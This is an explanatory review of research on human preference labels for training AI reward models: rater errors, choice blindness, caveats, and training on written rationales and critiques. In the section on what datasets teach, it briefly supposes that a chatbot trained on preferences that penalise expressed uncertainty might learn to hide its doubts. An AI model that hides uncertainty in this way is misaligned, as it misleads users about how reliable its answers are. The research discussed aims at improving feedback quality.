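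For the smaller model, reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. Reversing half of them, which leaves no information, lowered it by 17.4 points, to chance. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model it halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one when 32.6% were.

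The Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern, because random reversals, like guesses, shrink the score gap between two answers without changing their order. If 90% of raters choose A, reversing 18.75% of the labels at random leaves A with 75% and halves the gap, from $\ln 9$ to $\ln 3$. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the damage.

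Accuracy also misses some changes in ranking. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model and the uncorrupted model gave their higher score to different answers on 11% of test pairs, though two models trained on identical labels would also differ on some. To test the practical effect, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answers that the corrupted reward models scored highest, and graded those with the uncorrupted one. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This can mislead developers, but it is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of two, whatever the scores measure.

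Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were reversed. This is a little surprising, since a reversed label on a close pair misstates only a small difference. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what the reward model learns.

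If that is right, caveats such as "I went back and forth" would mark the labels where mistakes do the most harm. The experiment exaggerates the harm, though, because Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas raters who guess get half of them right.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Some of Wu's participants knew more than they wrote. Nine of the 50 never objected to a swap during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice swaps without objecting. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, and in eight of 30 rounds the screen then showed the one they had rejected. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swapped rounds, including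 more than four-fifths of those they had not objected to.

Knowing about the trick may have helped people reconstruct what had happened, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changes before anyone explained them. On average, participants' pupils also widened at the swapped pictures, including in rounds where they did not object. Ten people never objected. Nine of these thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway. Many of those who objected in only some rounds had blamed a slip of the finger or a computer fault.

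A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, gave weaker support, because participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. So people noticing a swap without saying so probably explains much of choice blindness in some settings and less in others.

Wu argues that a developer needn't distinguish a rater who notices an odd comparison and says nothing from one who doesn't notice, since both leave the same record. Their labels are the same, but the distinction matters for the comment box because a developer might get a caveat from a rater who assumes that odd comparisons are part of the job, and can't get one from a rater who has no doubt. Several of Grassi and colleagues' participants volunteered caveats when they explained their choices aloud, including one who said, "It was a 50:50 decision."

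In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested, without deceiving participants, how well people know what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between, for example, rental homes that differed in nine listed features, including size and nearby traffic. They then estimated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

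Participants probably had some inside knowledge of their weights, beyond what they could infer from their own choices. Morris and colleagues showed those choices to other people and paid them for accurate estimates of the weights, and these observers did worse than the participants. Still, individual participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

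Rating AI answers is harder than this task in at least one way, because nobody gives the rater a list of features that might matter. Participants also knew from the start to watch how they chose. And a test limited to listed features can't detect an influence like the position of the stockings. Raters' reasons are probably right more often than Nisbett and Wilson would have expected, particularly when two answers differ in a few obvious ways, but a confident, detailed reason is no more likely to be right.

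### Acts, knowledge and feelings

All of this evidence concerns reasons for choices. A rater who writes "A reads better" implies a claim about what caused the choice, but one who writes "I did not run the code" is reporting what they did, which they can get right without any insight into their own mind. Nisbett and Wilson made much the same distinction. They accepted that people know their own history and what they are paying attention to, and that they know what they feel better than any observer does. They were puzzled that people so often confuse this knowledge with knowledge of their mental processes.

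The remarks in this table are invented.

| Remark | What the rater claims to know | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| "I chose A because it reads better." | What caused the choice | Whether their other choices favour readable answers |
| "I did not run the code." | What they did | A log from the rating software |
| "I skipped the last section." | What they paid attention to | Scrolling and time on the page |
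| "I have never studied pharmacology." | Their own history | Qualifications, or a short test |
| "I am not sure." | What they feel | Repeat ratings, or questions with known answers |

Survey research offers some support for believing people who say they don't know something. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) asked people who had answered "don't know" to give their best guess. Their guesses were no better than chance, so they did lack the knowledge. Preference raters who lack the knowledge may not guess at random, though, because they can still judge style.

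One person's admission of ignorance can also be evidence about other people's confidence. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analyses 161 questions from 11 surveys and finds that the share of people answering "don't know" explains about half the variation in average confidence among those who did answer. If three of ten raters write that they can't judge a comparison, a developer might trust the other seven a little less, even if none of them expressed doubt. Most pipelines would need more raters per comparison to make this adjustment.

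People's reports of what they did can be false. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, compared people's answers to political quizzes with records of their web browsing. In the US sample of 409, who had seen a pledge not to look anything up, four people looked up answers and none of them admitted it. Eight others said they had used outside information, but the records showed no sign of this for six of them, and the other two had searched only for things unrelated to the quiz. These numbers are very small, and the people who cheated had a reason to lie. A rater who writes "I did not check the dose" is admitting to a shortcut, so the statement is more credible than "I checked everything".

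Software logs need interpreting too. In the German sample, 66% of people visited other websites during at least one survey, but only about a third of those were looking up answers. *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* (Höhne, Cornesse and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining logs with people's own reports, because each adds to the other. For instance, a log might show that a rater opened a medical website, and the rater's comment might explain that the page didn't cover the interaction between the two drugs.

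"I am not sure" is harder to check because it reports a feeling. The feeling can be useful even if the rater is wrong about its cause, as when someone blames a technical topic for a doubt that comes from a badly worded prompt. A more serious problem is that people who lack knowledge may not feel unsure. Munzert and colleagues found that Germans who felt politically competent were more likely to look up answers, while those who knew more were less likely to. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns cheating on quizzes, but it shows that felt competence and actual competence can predict opposite behaviour. A developer would do better to ask raters for facts, such as whether they have worked in a pharmacy, than to ask how well they know the subject.

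### What a caveat costs the rater

A truthful caveat may still cost the rater money. Suppose a rater is paid $0.60 per comparison and spends four minutes on each, earning $9 an hour. Spending another 30 seconds per comparison on a caveat cuts that to $8. Hourly pay removes this cost, although a strict time limit, like GlobalLogic's, brings some of it back.

Quality checks can also discourage honesty. Wu recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 95%. On a simple count, a worker with 192 approvals from 200 jobs falls below that rate after three more rejections. If a client might treat "I could not judge this" as laziness, it is safer to write a confident reason. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers filter out comparisons with high disagreement as low quality, so raters could reasonably conclude that clients prefer clear verdicts.

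It is hard to say how much these pressures suppress caveats. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a prize draw for each correct choice and found no significant effect on how often they reported swaps, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The prize also rewarded correct choices rather than speaking up, and a bonus for admitting ignorance might work quite differently.

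Automatic checks on comments are a poor substitute for giving raters a reason to write something useful. Wu's form required a minimum length and some variety of vocabulary, yet more than a third of the justifications for swapped answers were generic.

Raters may write too many caveats when a client requires them or when caveats protect the rater from blame. If Ana, the invented pharmacist, wrote "I may be wrong" on all 100 of her ratings, the developer could not tell her weaker ratings from her stronger ones. Google's instruction to note a lack of expertise could easily produce this kind of stock sentence. A developer can at least count how often each rater repeats the same words.

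Raters can also use a chatbot to write their comments. This does little harm if the rater types "didnt run code" and the chatbot only corrects the spelling. But if the rater pastes in the whole comparison and asks for a comment, the rationale is the chatbot's output, and any caveat is made up, because the chatbot has no information about what the rater did. Wu disabled copying and pasting, which makes this less convenient, but a rater can still retype a chatbot's sentences. Checking comments against logs would reveal when a rater describes a web search they never made, unless they could have made it on a phone.

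## Do reward models improve when they are trained on raters' reasons?

A rater can be wrong about why they chose an answer and still name a real difference between the two answers. A reward model might learn something from that reason that the choice alone doesn't show. In 2024, NVIDIA tested this for *HelpSteer2-Preference* by training versions of Llama 3.1 70B on almost the same comparisons and varying what they had to predict. The versions that learned to write raters' justifications did worse than those that learned only which answer had won. Several other studies report that written reasons help, but they used the text differently, and in some of them a machine wrote it.

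### Winner, strength or justification

NVIDIA tested its reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 items in which a model picks the better of two answers. The overall score averages four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (a good answer against a great one), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

The plain Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5, and so did Meta's version with a margin for stronger preferences. NVIDIA then tried its own way of using preference strength, which multiplies the loss:

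$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data. In the ibuprofen example, a "much better" rating would raise the plain loss from 0.37 to 1.11, compared with 2.31 with a margin of 3. Unlike the margin, the multiplier doesn't set a target for the gap between the scores.

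The scaled loss scored 92.7. NVIDIA suggests that the scaled loss also limits the damage from mistaken ratings, since raters probably make more mistakes when the difference between responses is slight, but NVIDIA did not test this separately.

Raters' numerical ratings helped produce the best reward model, which NVIDIA built in three steps. NVIDIA first trained the model to predict raters' helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, which gave a score of 93.0. Further training with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7. NVIDIA then moved the model's weights further in the direction that the second step had moved them, which raised the score to 94.1.

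For the versions trained on reasons, the prompt showed both answers and asked which was better. The target was a rater's own text, with the reasons first and a sentence naming the winner at the end. The loss was the ordinary one for language models, which sums the surprise at each successive word or word fragment $t_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log \pi(t_k \mid x, A, B, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

NVIDIA used up to three justifications per comparison and added a copy of each with the two answers swapped. It also trained models on shorter targets in the same format.

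| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (the original Llama model as judge) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Reasons, then the winner | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The sentence naming the winner | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only "Response 1" or "Response 2" | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
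| A score for each answer, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| A score for each answer, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The justification model scores 3.4 points below the plain Bradley-Terry model. The format accounts for 1.5 of those points, because the model that named only the winner trailed by that much too. NVIDIA suspects that comparing two answers at once is harder than scoring them one at a time. The other 1.9 points come from adding the justifications. NVIDIA's explanation is that a model can learn why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations.

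Length is probably another reason. A justification averages about 100 words, and only a few of them show which response the rater preferred. Most of the loss therefore trains the model to imitate raters' prose, whereas with the shortest target, all of it trains the model to predict the verdict.

The category scores are more favorable to reasons than the overall score. On Chat-Hard, the justification model beat both the winner-only model and the plain Bradley-Terry model. Its overall deficit comes mainly from Reasoning, where it trailed the winner-only model by six points. The comparisons came from general conversation, which NVIDIA considers closest to Chat-Hard. NVIDIA thinks raters' reasoning may not carry over to mathematics and code. So reasons may have helped on the kind of task raters wrote them for.

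But this evidence is weak. With one justification per comparison, the Chat-Hard score dropped to 71.7, so a two-point lead in that category could easily be luck. NVIDIA also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which makes small differences harder to trust. It warns that the dataset was small (about 6,600 tasks), that the text was free-form, and that other data could lead to a different conclusion.

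Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 often don't carry over to other tests. They list NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model at 93.9 on RewardBench but 71.6 on average over seven benchmarks. One of their own models, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 90.3 on RewardBench but averaged 75.2 over the seven. A two-point difference between training on reasons and training on winners might well disappear, or reverse, on a better test.

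### Rationales as an extra target

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, kept the usual training on choices and added the reasons to it. They trained a chatbot by direct preference optimisation. With $\Delta$ for the gap that this method uses in place of a difference in scores, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) - \gamma \log \pi(\text{rationale} \mid x,\; y_w \text{ beat } y_l)$$

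The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is small when the chatbot, given which answer won, assigns a high probability to the rationale. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much weight the rationale gets.

A language model wrote these rationales, not a rater. The researchers gave it the prompt, both answers and the preference between them, and had it explain the preference. In the main experiments, it was the same 7-billion-parameter model that they then trained. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the preferences also came from a language model.

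GPT-4o judged the results. On the other dataset, Orca, the ordinary method needed about 9,000 comparisons to reach a win rate of roughly 60% against the chatbot before preference training. The version with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 and eventually passed 66%. Head to head, the version with rationales beat the ordinary method more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

The chatbot trained without rationales may have been a weak baseline. Its answers were more than five times as long as those of the chatbot trained with rationales, even though the preferred answers in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones. Part of the gain from rationales may come from preventing such long answers. Accuracy on a trivia test differed much less, at 34.9% without rationales and 35.7% with them.

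The content of the rationales did matter. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales among comparisons, the chatbot trained on them won less than 1% of contests against the one trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning instead, the chatbot won 10%. General rationales, which mention things like clarity and directness, also worked faster than detailed ones that pick out particular passages. Just and colleagues think the general ones transfer more easily from one example to the next.

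They also offer a proof that rationales reduce the data needed, but it fits the experiment poorly. It assumes that the rationale nearly determines the winner and that the winner nearly determines the rationale. Taken literally, the second assumption means that almost all rationales for a given verdict are alike. The proof also assumes that the model can read the rationale when it predicts the winner, whereas in the experiment the model learns to write the rationale. Finally, the proof compares upper limits on the error, so it doesn't show that the actual error is lower.

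The first assumption would be a bad way to decide which comments to keep. "No medical background" shows how far to trust the rater's choice, but this standard would treat it as irrelevant because it doesn't indicate which answer won. A machine couldn't have supplied that remark, because it is given only the two answers and the winner, with no information about the rater.

### Critiques as a check on the model's reasoning

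In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text that people had written, without training a model to copy it. They worked with generative reward models, which write an assessment of two answers before naming the better one. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the answer that raters preferred and 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can earn that reward half the time by guessing, whatever it writes in its assessment.

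Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with the human ones in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset to see how often a right verdict came with a bad assessment. The model's critique didn't match the human one in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A mismatch isn't always a flaw, since a model's critique may include something that the rater missed.

To turn the comparison into a reward, their method uses a language model to extract the main points from the human's critique and the reward model's critique. It then measures their overlap with an F1 score, which combines the share of the reward model's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the reward model also made. Suppose a rater faults ibuprofen answer A for ignoring the kidneys and for not mentioning a pharmacist, while the reward model faults it for ignoring the kidneys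 and for its punctuation. Each critique has two points and they share one, so F1 is 0.5. The reward model gets a bonus only when F1 is above 0.5, so it gets none here.

A correct verdict scores 1, or $1 + \lambda$ if the critique also matches, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. A wrong verdict scores 0, however good the critique.

In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini, the small language model used to judge the critiques, correctly classified 42 as sound or flawed when it could compare them with a human critique. Without the human critique, it got 24 right, which is about chance. The human critique evidently contained something that this model couldn't supply.

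Training with the bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists for the version with the bonus average only 63.4%. The gain is therefore about 1.9 points instead of 3.2, though still respectable. The critiques also changed in a useful direction, with more words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" and fewer such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

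Most datasets have human critiques for only some comparisons, or for none. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus where a critique existed and used the verdict alone elsewhere, the model did worse than with no bonus. They had to train another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without critiques, and keep updating it as the reward model's writing changed.

The method also treats the recorded choice as correct. If the raters preferred the dangerous ibuprofen answer, a reward model that explains the kidney risk perfectly and picks the other answer gets zero reward. This rule was sensible in the experiments, where removing it lowered the average to 62.8%, but it prevents critiques from being used to correct an uninformed choice.

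*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a language model to turn human critiques into evaluation criteria that also apply to other comparisons. A separate critic uses these criteria to reward the generative reward model and guide it towards better critiques. The paper reports consistent gains on seven reward-model benchmarks. Once trained, the reward model runs without the critic or any human text.

### Criteria as an input

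A rater's reason can also be an input to the reward model. Of the two ibuprofen answers, A is easier to read and B is safer. If one rater picks A for readability and another picks B for safety, an ordinary reward model receives contradictory labels for the same pair. If the model also takes the criterion $c$ as input, so that its score is $r(c, x, y)$ instead of $r(x, y)$, it can learn both preferences.

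Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, trained a reward model this way for text, images and video. They used 248,000 ordinary comparisons and 69,000 that put the criterion before the answers as an instruction, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. On a test set where three doctoral students had written the criteria and chosen the winners, the model matched their choices 73.7% of the time, excluding ties. Jin and colleagues report that the comparisons with criteria were crucial for teaching the model to adjust its scores to a stated preference.

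However, the criteria in the training data came from GPT-4o, not from raters. It read two answers, made up a preference that would favour one of them, and supplied the matching label. This usefully teaches a reward model to apply a criterion, but it doesn't recover why anybody made an existing choice. People also found criteria hard to write. The researchers discarded 23% of the test items because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the preferences conflicted.

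Liu and colleagues gave criteria to the raters instead. For each comparison, a language model described the task, the qualities a user would want, and how to decide between the answers. They trained the final reward model on the choices alone, without these descriptions, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

They tested how much such help was worth by having the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The reward model started with an average score of 71.0:

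| What the raters had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with the task description and criteria | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The 0.7-point gain from the criteria is hard to distinguish from chance, because the three sets produced reward models that differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The gain from the full procedure is more convincing. That procedure required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run code. Some of the improvement may come from the AI assistants' judgement, although the rules forbade raters to rely on them entirely.

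This suggests that when a rater would otherwise write "I did not check the dose", the developer's money may be best spent on letting them check it, because knowing whether the dose is right is more useful than a note that it is unverified.

### Reasons as a check on the dataset

Developers can also use reasons to find out what a dataset teaches, instead of training on them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds what raters reward without reading their explanations. It converts the two answers in each comparison to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network to describe each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model then names the features, for example "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how each one affects an answer's chance of winning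 with length held constant.

A language model checked the features against raters' explanations for 5,000 comparisons in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. It judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. So the explanations reflect real differences between the answers, though a third of them are vague enough to match almost anything.

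This doesn't show that the explanations give the true causes of the choices. In Wu's study, participants who defended an answer they had rejected often described it accurately, so their invented reasons would pass the same test.

Movva and colleagues found some features that would worry a developer. In Anthropic's public dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. A chatbot trained on those choices might learn to hide its doubts in general. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. The safety score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing,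 and its other scores barely changed.

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read examples, sustainability seemed to be irrelevant to the questions. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of these raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained only on the choices can't be expected to make this distinction and might mark down sustainability everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also collected raters' explanations, so a developer could look up what the raters said.

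The method is better suited to matters of taste than of fact. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the numerical representations they use are unlikely to capture correctness. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that derives written principles from preference data, also looks for biases in the feedback. In the ibuprofen example, either method might reveal that raters like tidy answers but wouldn't reveal that they couldn't assess the drug interaction.

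### Why the results conflict

NVIDIA and Just et al. both trained models to produce reasons but got opposite results, probably partly because they ordered the text differently. NVIDIA's models wrote their reasons before the verdict, so a bad argument could lead them to the wrong one. Just et al. put the rationale after the verdict, and their finished chatbot never had to write one. They also kept a separate term for the choice in the training objective, so the rationale text couldn't displace it.

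The studies also used different kinds of text. Raters wrote NVIDIA's justifications freely, while a language model wrote the rationales when prompted. Text generated by the model being trained should be particularly easy for it to learn. Neither study trained on both human and machine text, so we can't tell how much this difference mattered.

Wang and colleagues' gain is easier to reconcile with NVIDIA's loss because they compared two generative reward models. Several ordinary scoring models of similar size still did better on the same benchmarks. The best of them, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.7%, against 63.4% for the generative model with 7 billion. The models had different training data, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone, but it fits NVIDIA's finding that the generative format itself reduces accuracy. Human critiques can improve a model that writes out its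 reasoning before giving a verdict without making it better than one that only gives scores.

A fairer test would add a small term for raters' reasons to an ordinary scoring model and change nothing else. OpenAI tried something similar for WebGPT with raters' additional ratings and found no significant gain, but those ratings were numbers, not explanations.

None of these studies isolates caveats, and their results could mislead a developer who applied them directly to caveats. A reward model trained to reproduce raters' comments would learn to write "I have no medical background", which describes the rater and doesn't help the model score answers. A bonus for matching the rater's main points would reward the same sentence, unless the step that extracts those points dropped it, and then the caveat would have no effect.

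Reasons can even do harm when the caveat is missing. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes people choosing mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. Someone who prefers one for its colour and shape probably doesn't care about weight, and the method uses such hints to add to the preference data. This inference is reasonable for mushrooms. But if a rater writes only "A reads better" about the ibuprofen answers, the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that medical accuracy doesn't matter to them. The caveat "No medical background" would show that they couldn't judge it.

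## Does training a model directly on written feedback beat training it on scores?

Even when a developer trains a reward model on raters' reasons, the chatbot still learns from a score. The developer can also use written feedback to train the chatbot more directly. For example, a rater might comment on the tidy ibuprofen answer, "It ignores the risk to the kidneys and should mention a pharmacist." The chatbot can use that comment to rewrite the answer, and the developer can then train it on the better version. A score of 2 out of 10 would show only that something was wrong with the answer.

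*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and arranges them along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number. The right-hand column applies the survey's four groups to the invented comment.

| Group | What the developer does with the text | What is left of the comment |
|---|---|---|
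| Feedback-conditioned modelling | Keeps it next to the answer during training | All of it |
| Self-improvement | Uses it to decide which answers to train on | Answers that mention the kidneys |
| Process supervision | Turns it into a score for each step | A low score for "ibuprofen is fine" |
| Preference shaping | Turns it into one comparison | "B beat A" |

The spectrum orders methods by how much of the text they keep, not by how well they work. Tayal and colleagues write that it is unclear when written feedback improves a model or lets it learn from fewer examples. They also think cheap judgements from language models increasingly justify reducing text to a score.

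### When text should speed up learning

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question for an idealised learner. In their main example, the learner must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps, choosing among $|\mathcal{S}|$ options at each step. They measure difficulty by the longest run of attempts in which earlier feedback never determines the next attempt's reward. The last column ignores constant factors and assumes ten options per step and five steps.

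| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

If the learner is told only whether the whole solution is correct, it has to get all five steps right at once. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can try the ten options for that step and then move on to the next. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from locating the mistake.

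The learner in this theory receives no scores, so it must be able to tell whether a hypothesis about the task fits the feedback, and what reward any answer would get if the hypothesis were true. The feedback must also be unbiased, which means that on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback also makes it possible to distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards, learning from it is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the rewards.

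Raters without medical training could easily break the rule against bias. If they keep writing that the tidy ibuprofen answer is "clear and complete", their comments fit the false hypothesis that it is the better answer. The caveat "no medical background" fits every hypothesis about ibuprofen, so it can't rule any of them out. To use it, a developer would have to include the rater's reliability in the hypotheses.

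Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm that maintains several hypotheses at once, and it did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than ordinary prompting of the same model. Both methods received written feedback, though, so this comparison doesn't test written feedback against scores.

### Remarks that become a reward

A developer can learn more from a rater's comment than which option the rater preferred, and still train an ordinary reward model. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) did this with a robot arm in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. A choice between two movements gives at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible outcomes, while a comment such as "Move farther from the stove" also identifies what matters.

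They began with pairs of recorded movements and sentences describing how the two differed. They trained a model to represent each movement as a list of numbers $\phi$ and each sentence as a list $\psi$, so that $\phi_B - \phi_A$ pointed in the same direction as the $\psi$ of the sentence describing the change from A to B. A user could then watch a single movement and comment on it. The system treated $\phi + \psi$ as an imaginary movement that followed the comment, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model to score it above the original.

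The system also made a second inference from each remark, based on the assumption that users mention whatever would help most. It trained the reward model to score $\phi + \psi$ above $\phi + \psi'$, where $\psi'$ is a remark the user could have made but didn't. One remark therefore produced several comparisons. In simulations, the two inferences together worked better than either alone.

In a test with a real robot, ten people taught it to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by comparing movements and 20 by typing remarks. They rated the version trained on remarks 23.9% higher on average. Remarks also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, because people had to watch only one movement. Still, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six said so of remarks. The sample is small, but this is one of the fairer tests of written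 feedback because people wrote it themselves and the number of queries was equal.

The robot's users could all see the pan, so if they didn't mention it, they probably had no complaint about it. With chatbots, assuming that raters have no complaint about what they don't mention carries the same risk as concluding from "A reads better" that a rater doesn't care about medical accuracy.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments and found that descriptions generally worked best. This only weakly supports written feedback, because the descriptions were numbers calculated from the true reward.

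### Revise the answer, then drop the critique

An early method for language models used the critique once and then threw it away. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call it imitation learning from language feedback, and they tested it on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A model writes a summary.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming.
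3. A model writes five revisions, with the post, the summary and the feedback in front of it.
4. The same model picks the revision that best follows the feedback.
5. The developer fine-tunes GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step removes both the first summary and the critique, so GPT-3 can learn what a better summary looks like but not what was wrong with the first one.

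Paid annotators wrote feedback on summaries of 5,000 posts. For each post, the same person also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one, so the researchers could test several kinds of training data from the same people. Judges preferred the output of the model trained on revised summaries over a human-written summary 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for the model trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for the one trained on the unrevised summaries.

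A reward model trained on the comparisons did better than all of these when Scheurer and colleagues used it to choose the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. The contest was unequal because the model trained on feedback had only one attempt per post. When they let that model write 64 summaries too and had the reward model choose, judges preferred the result to a human summary 50.8% of the time. That figure comes from a separate evaluation, but it suggests that critiques and comparisons provided somewhat different information.

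The critiques may have contributed less than the final results suggest, because much of the benefit came from asking for a second draft. Judges preferred the model's revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when it revised without feedback and 63.9% of the time when it had feedback, with a standard error of about two points for each estimate. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%, but even those revisions included the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time, so a good deal of what people had written was lost before fine-tuning began.

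A caveat would fit badly into this procedure. If the annotator had written "I only skimmed the post", the model would have no change to make, and there would be no basis for choosing the revision that best followed the feedback.

### Text as an addition to the reward

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the reward and added critiques. They wanted the model to answer better on its first attempt, when no critic is available.

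Their first method, self-distillation, has the model answer a question $x_0$, read a critique and write a second answer $y_1$. Training then makes $y_1$ more likely as a response to the original question, as if the model had needed no help. The size of the push depends on

$$A = R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the second answer and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward for first answers to that question. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and all eight are right after the critiques. The average is 0.25, so each second answer gets a push of 0.75. If the developer had compared the second answers only with each other, all eight would have been average and the model would have learned nothing from them.

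Their other method, feedback modelling, keeps the usual reward and adds a term that trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer. Just and colleagues used rationales in preference training in a similar way.

The main comparison was with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right, with no critique given during the test.

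| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critiques between attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

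The gains are very large on logic puzzles and modest on mathematics. One likely reason is that the untrained model solved hardly any of the puzzles. When every attempt fails, the scores are all zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but a written critique can still point to the mistake. Raters who compare two chatbot answers always produce a winner, so preference training doesn't run out of signal in this way and might gain less from written feedback.

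The fourth column shows that including critiques in training isn't enough. On three of the four tests, GRPO with critiques did no better than GRPO without them. The version with critiques trained the model to use a critic's help, which it didn't have at test time.

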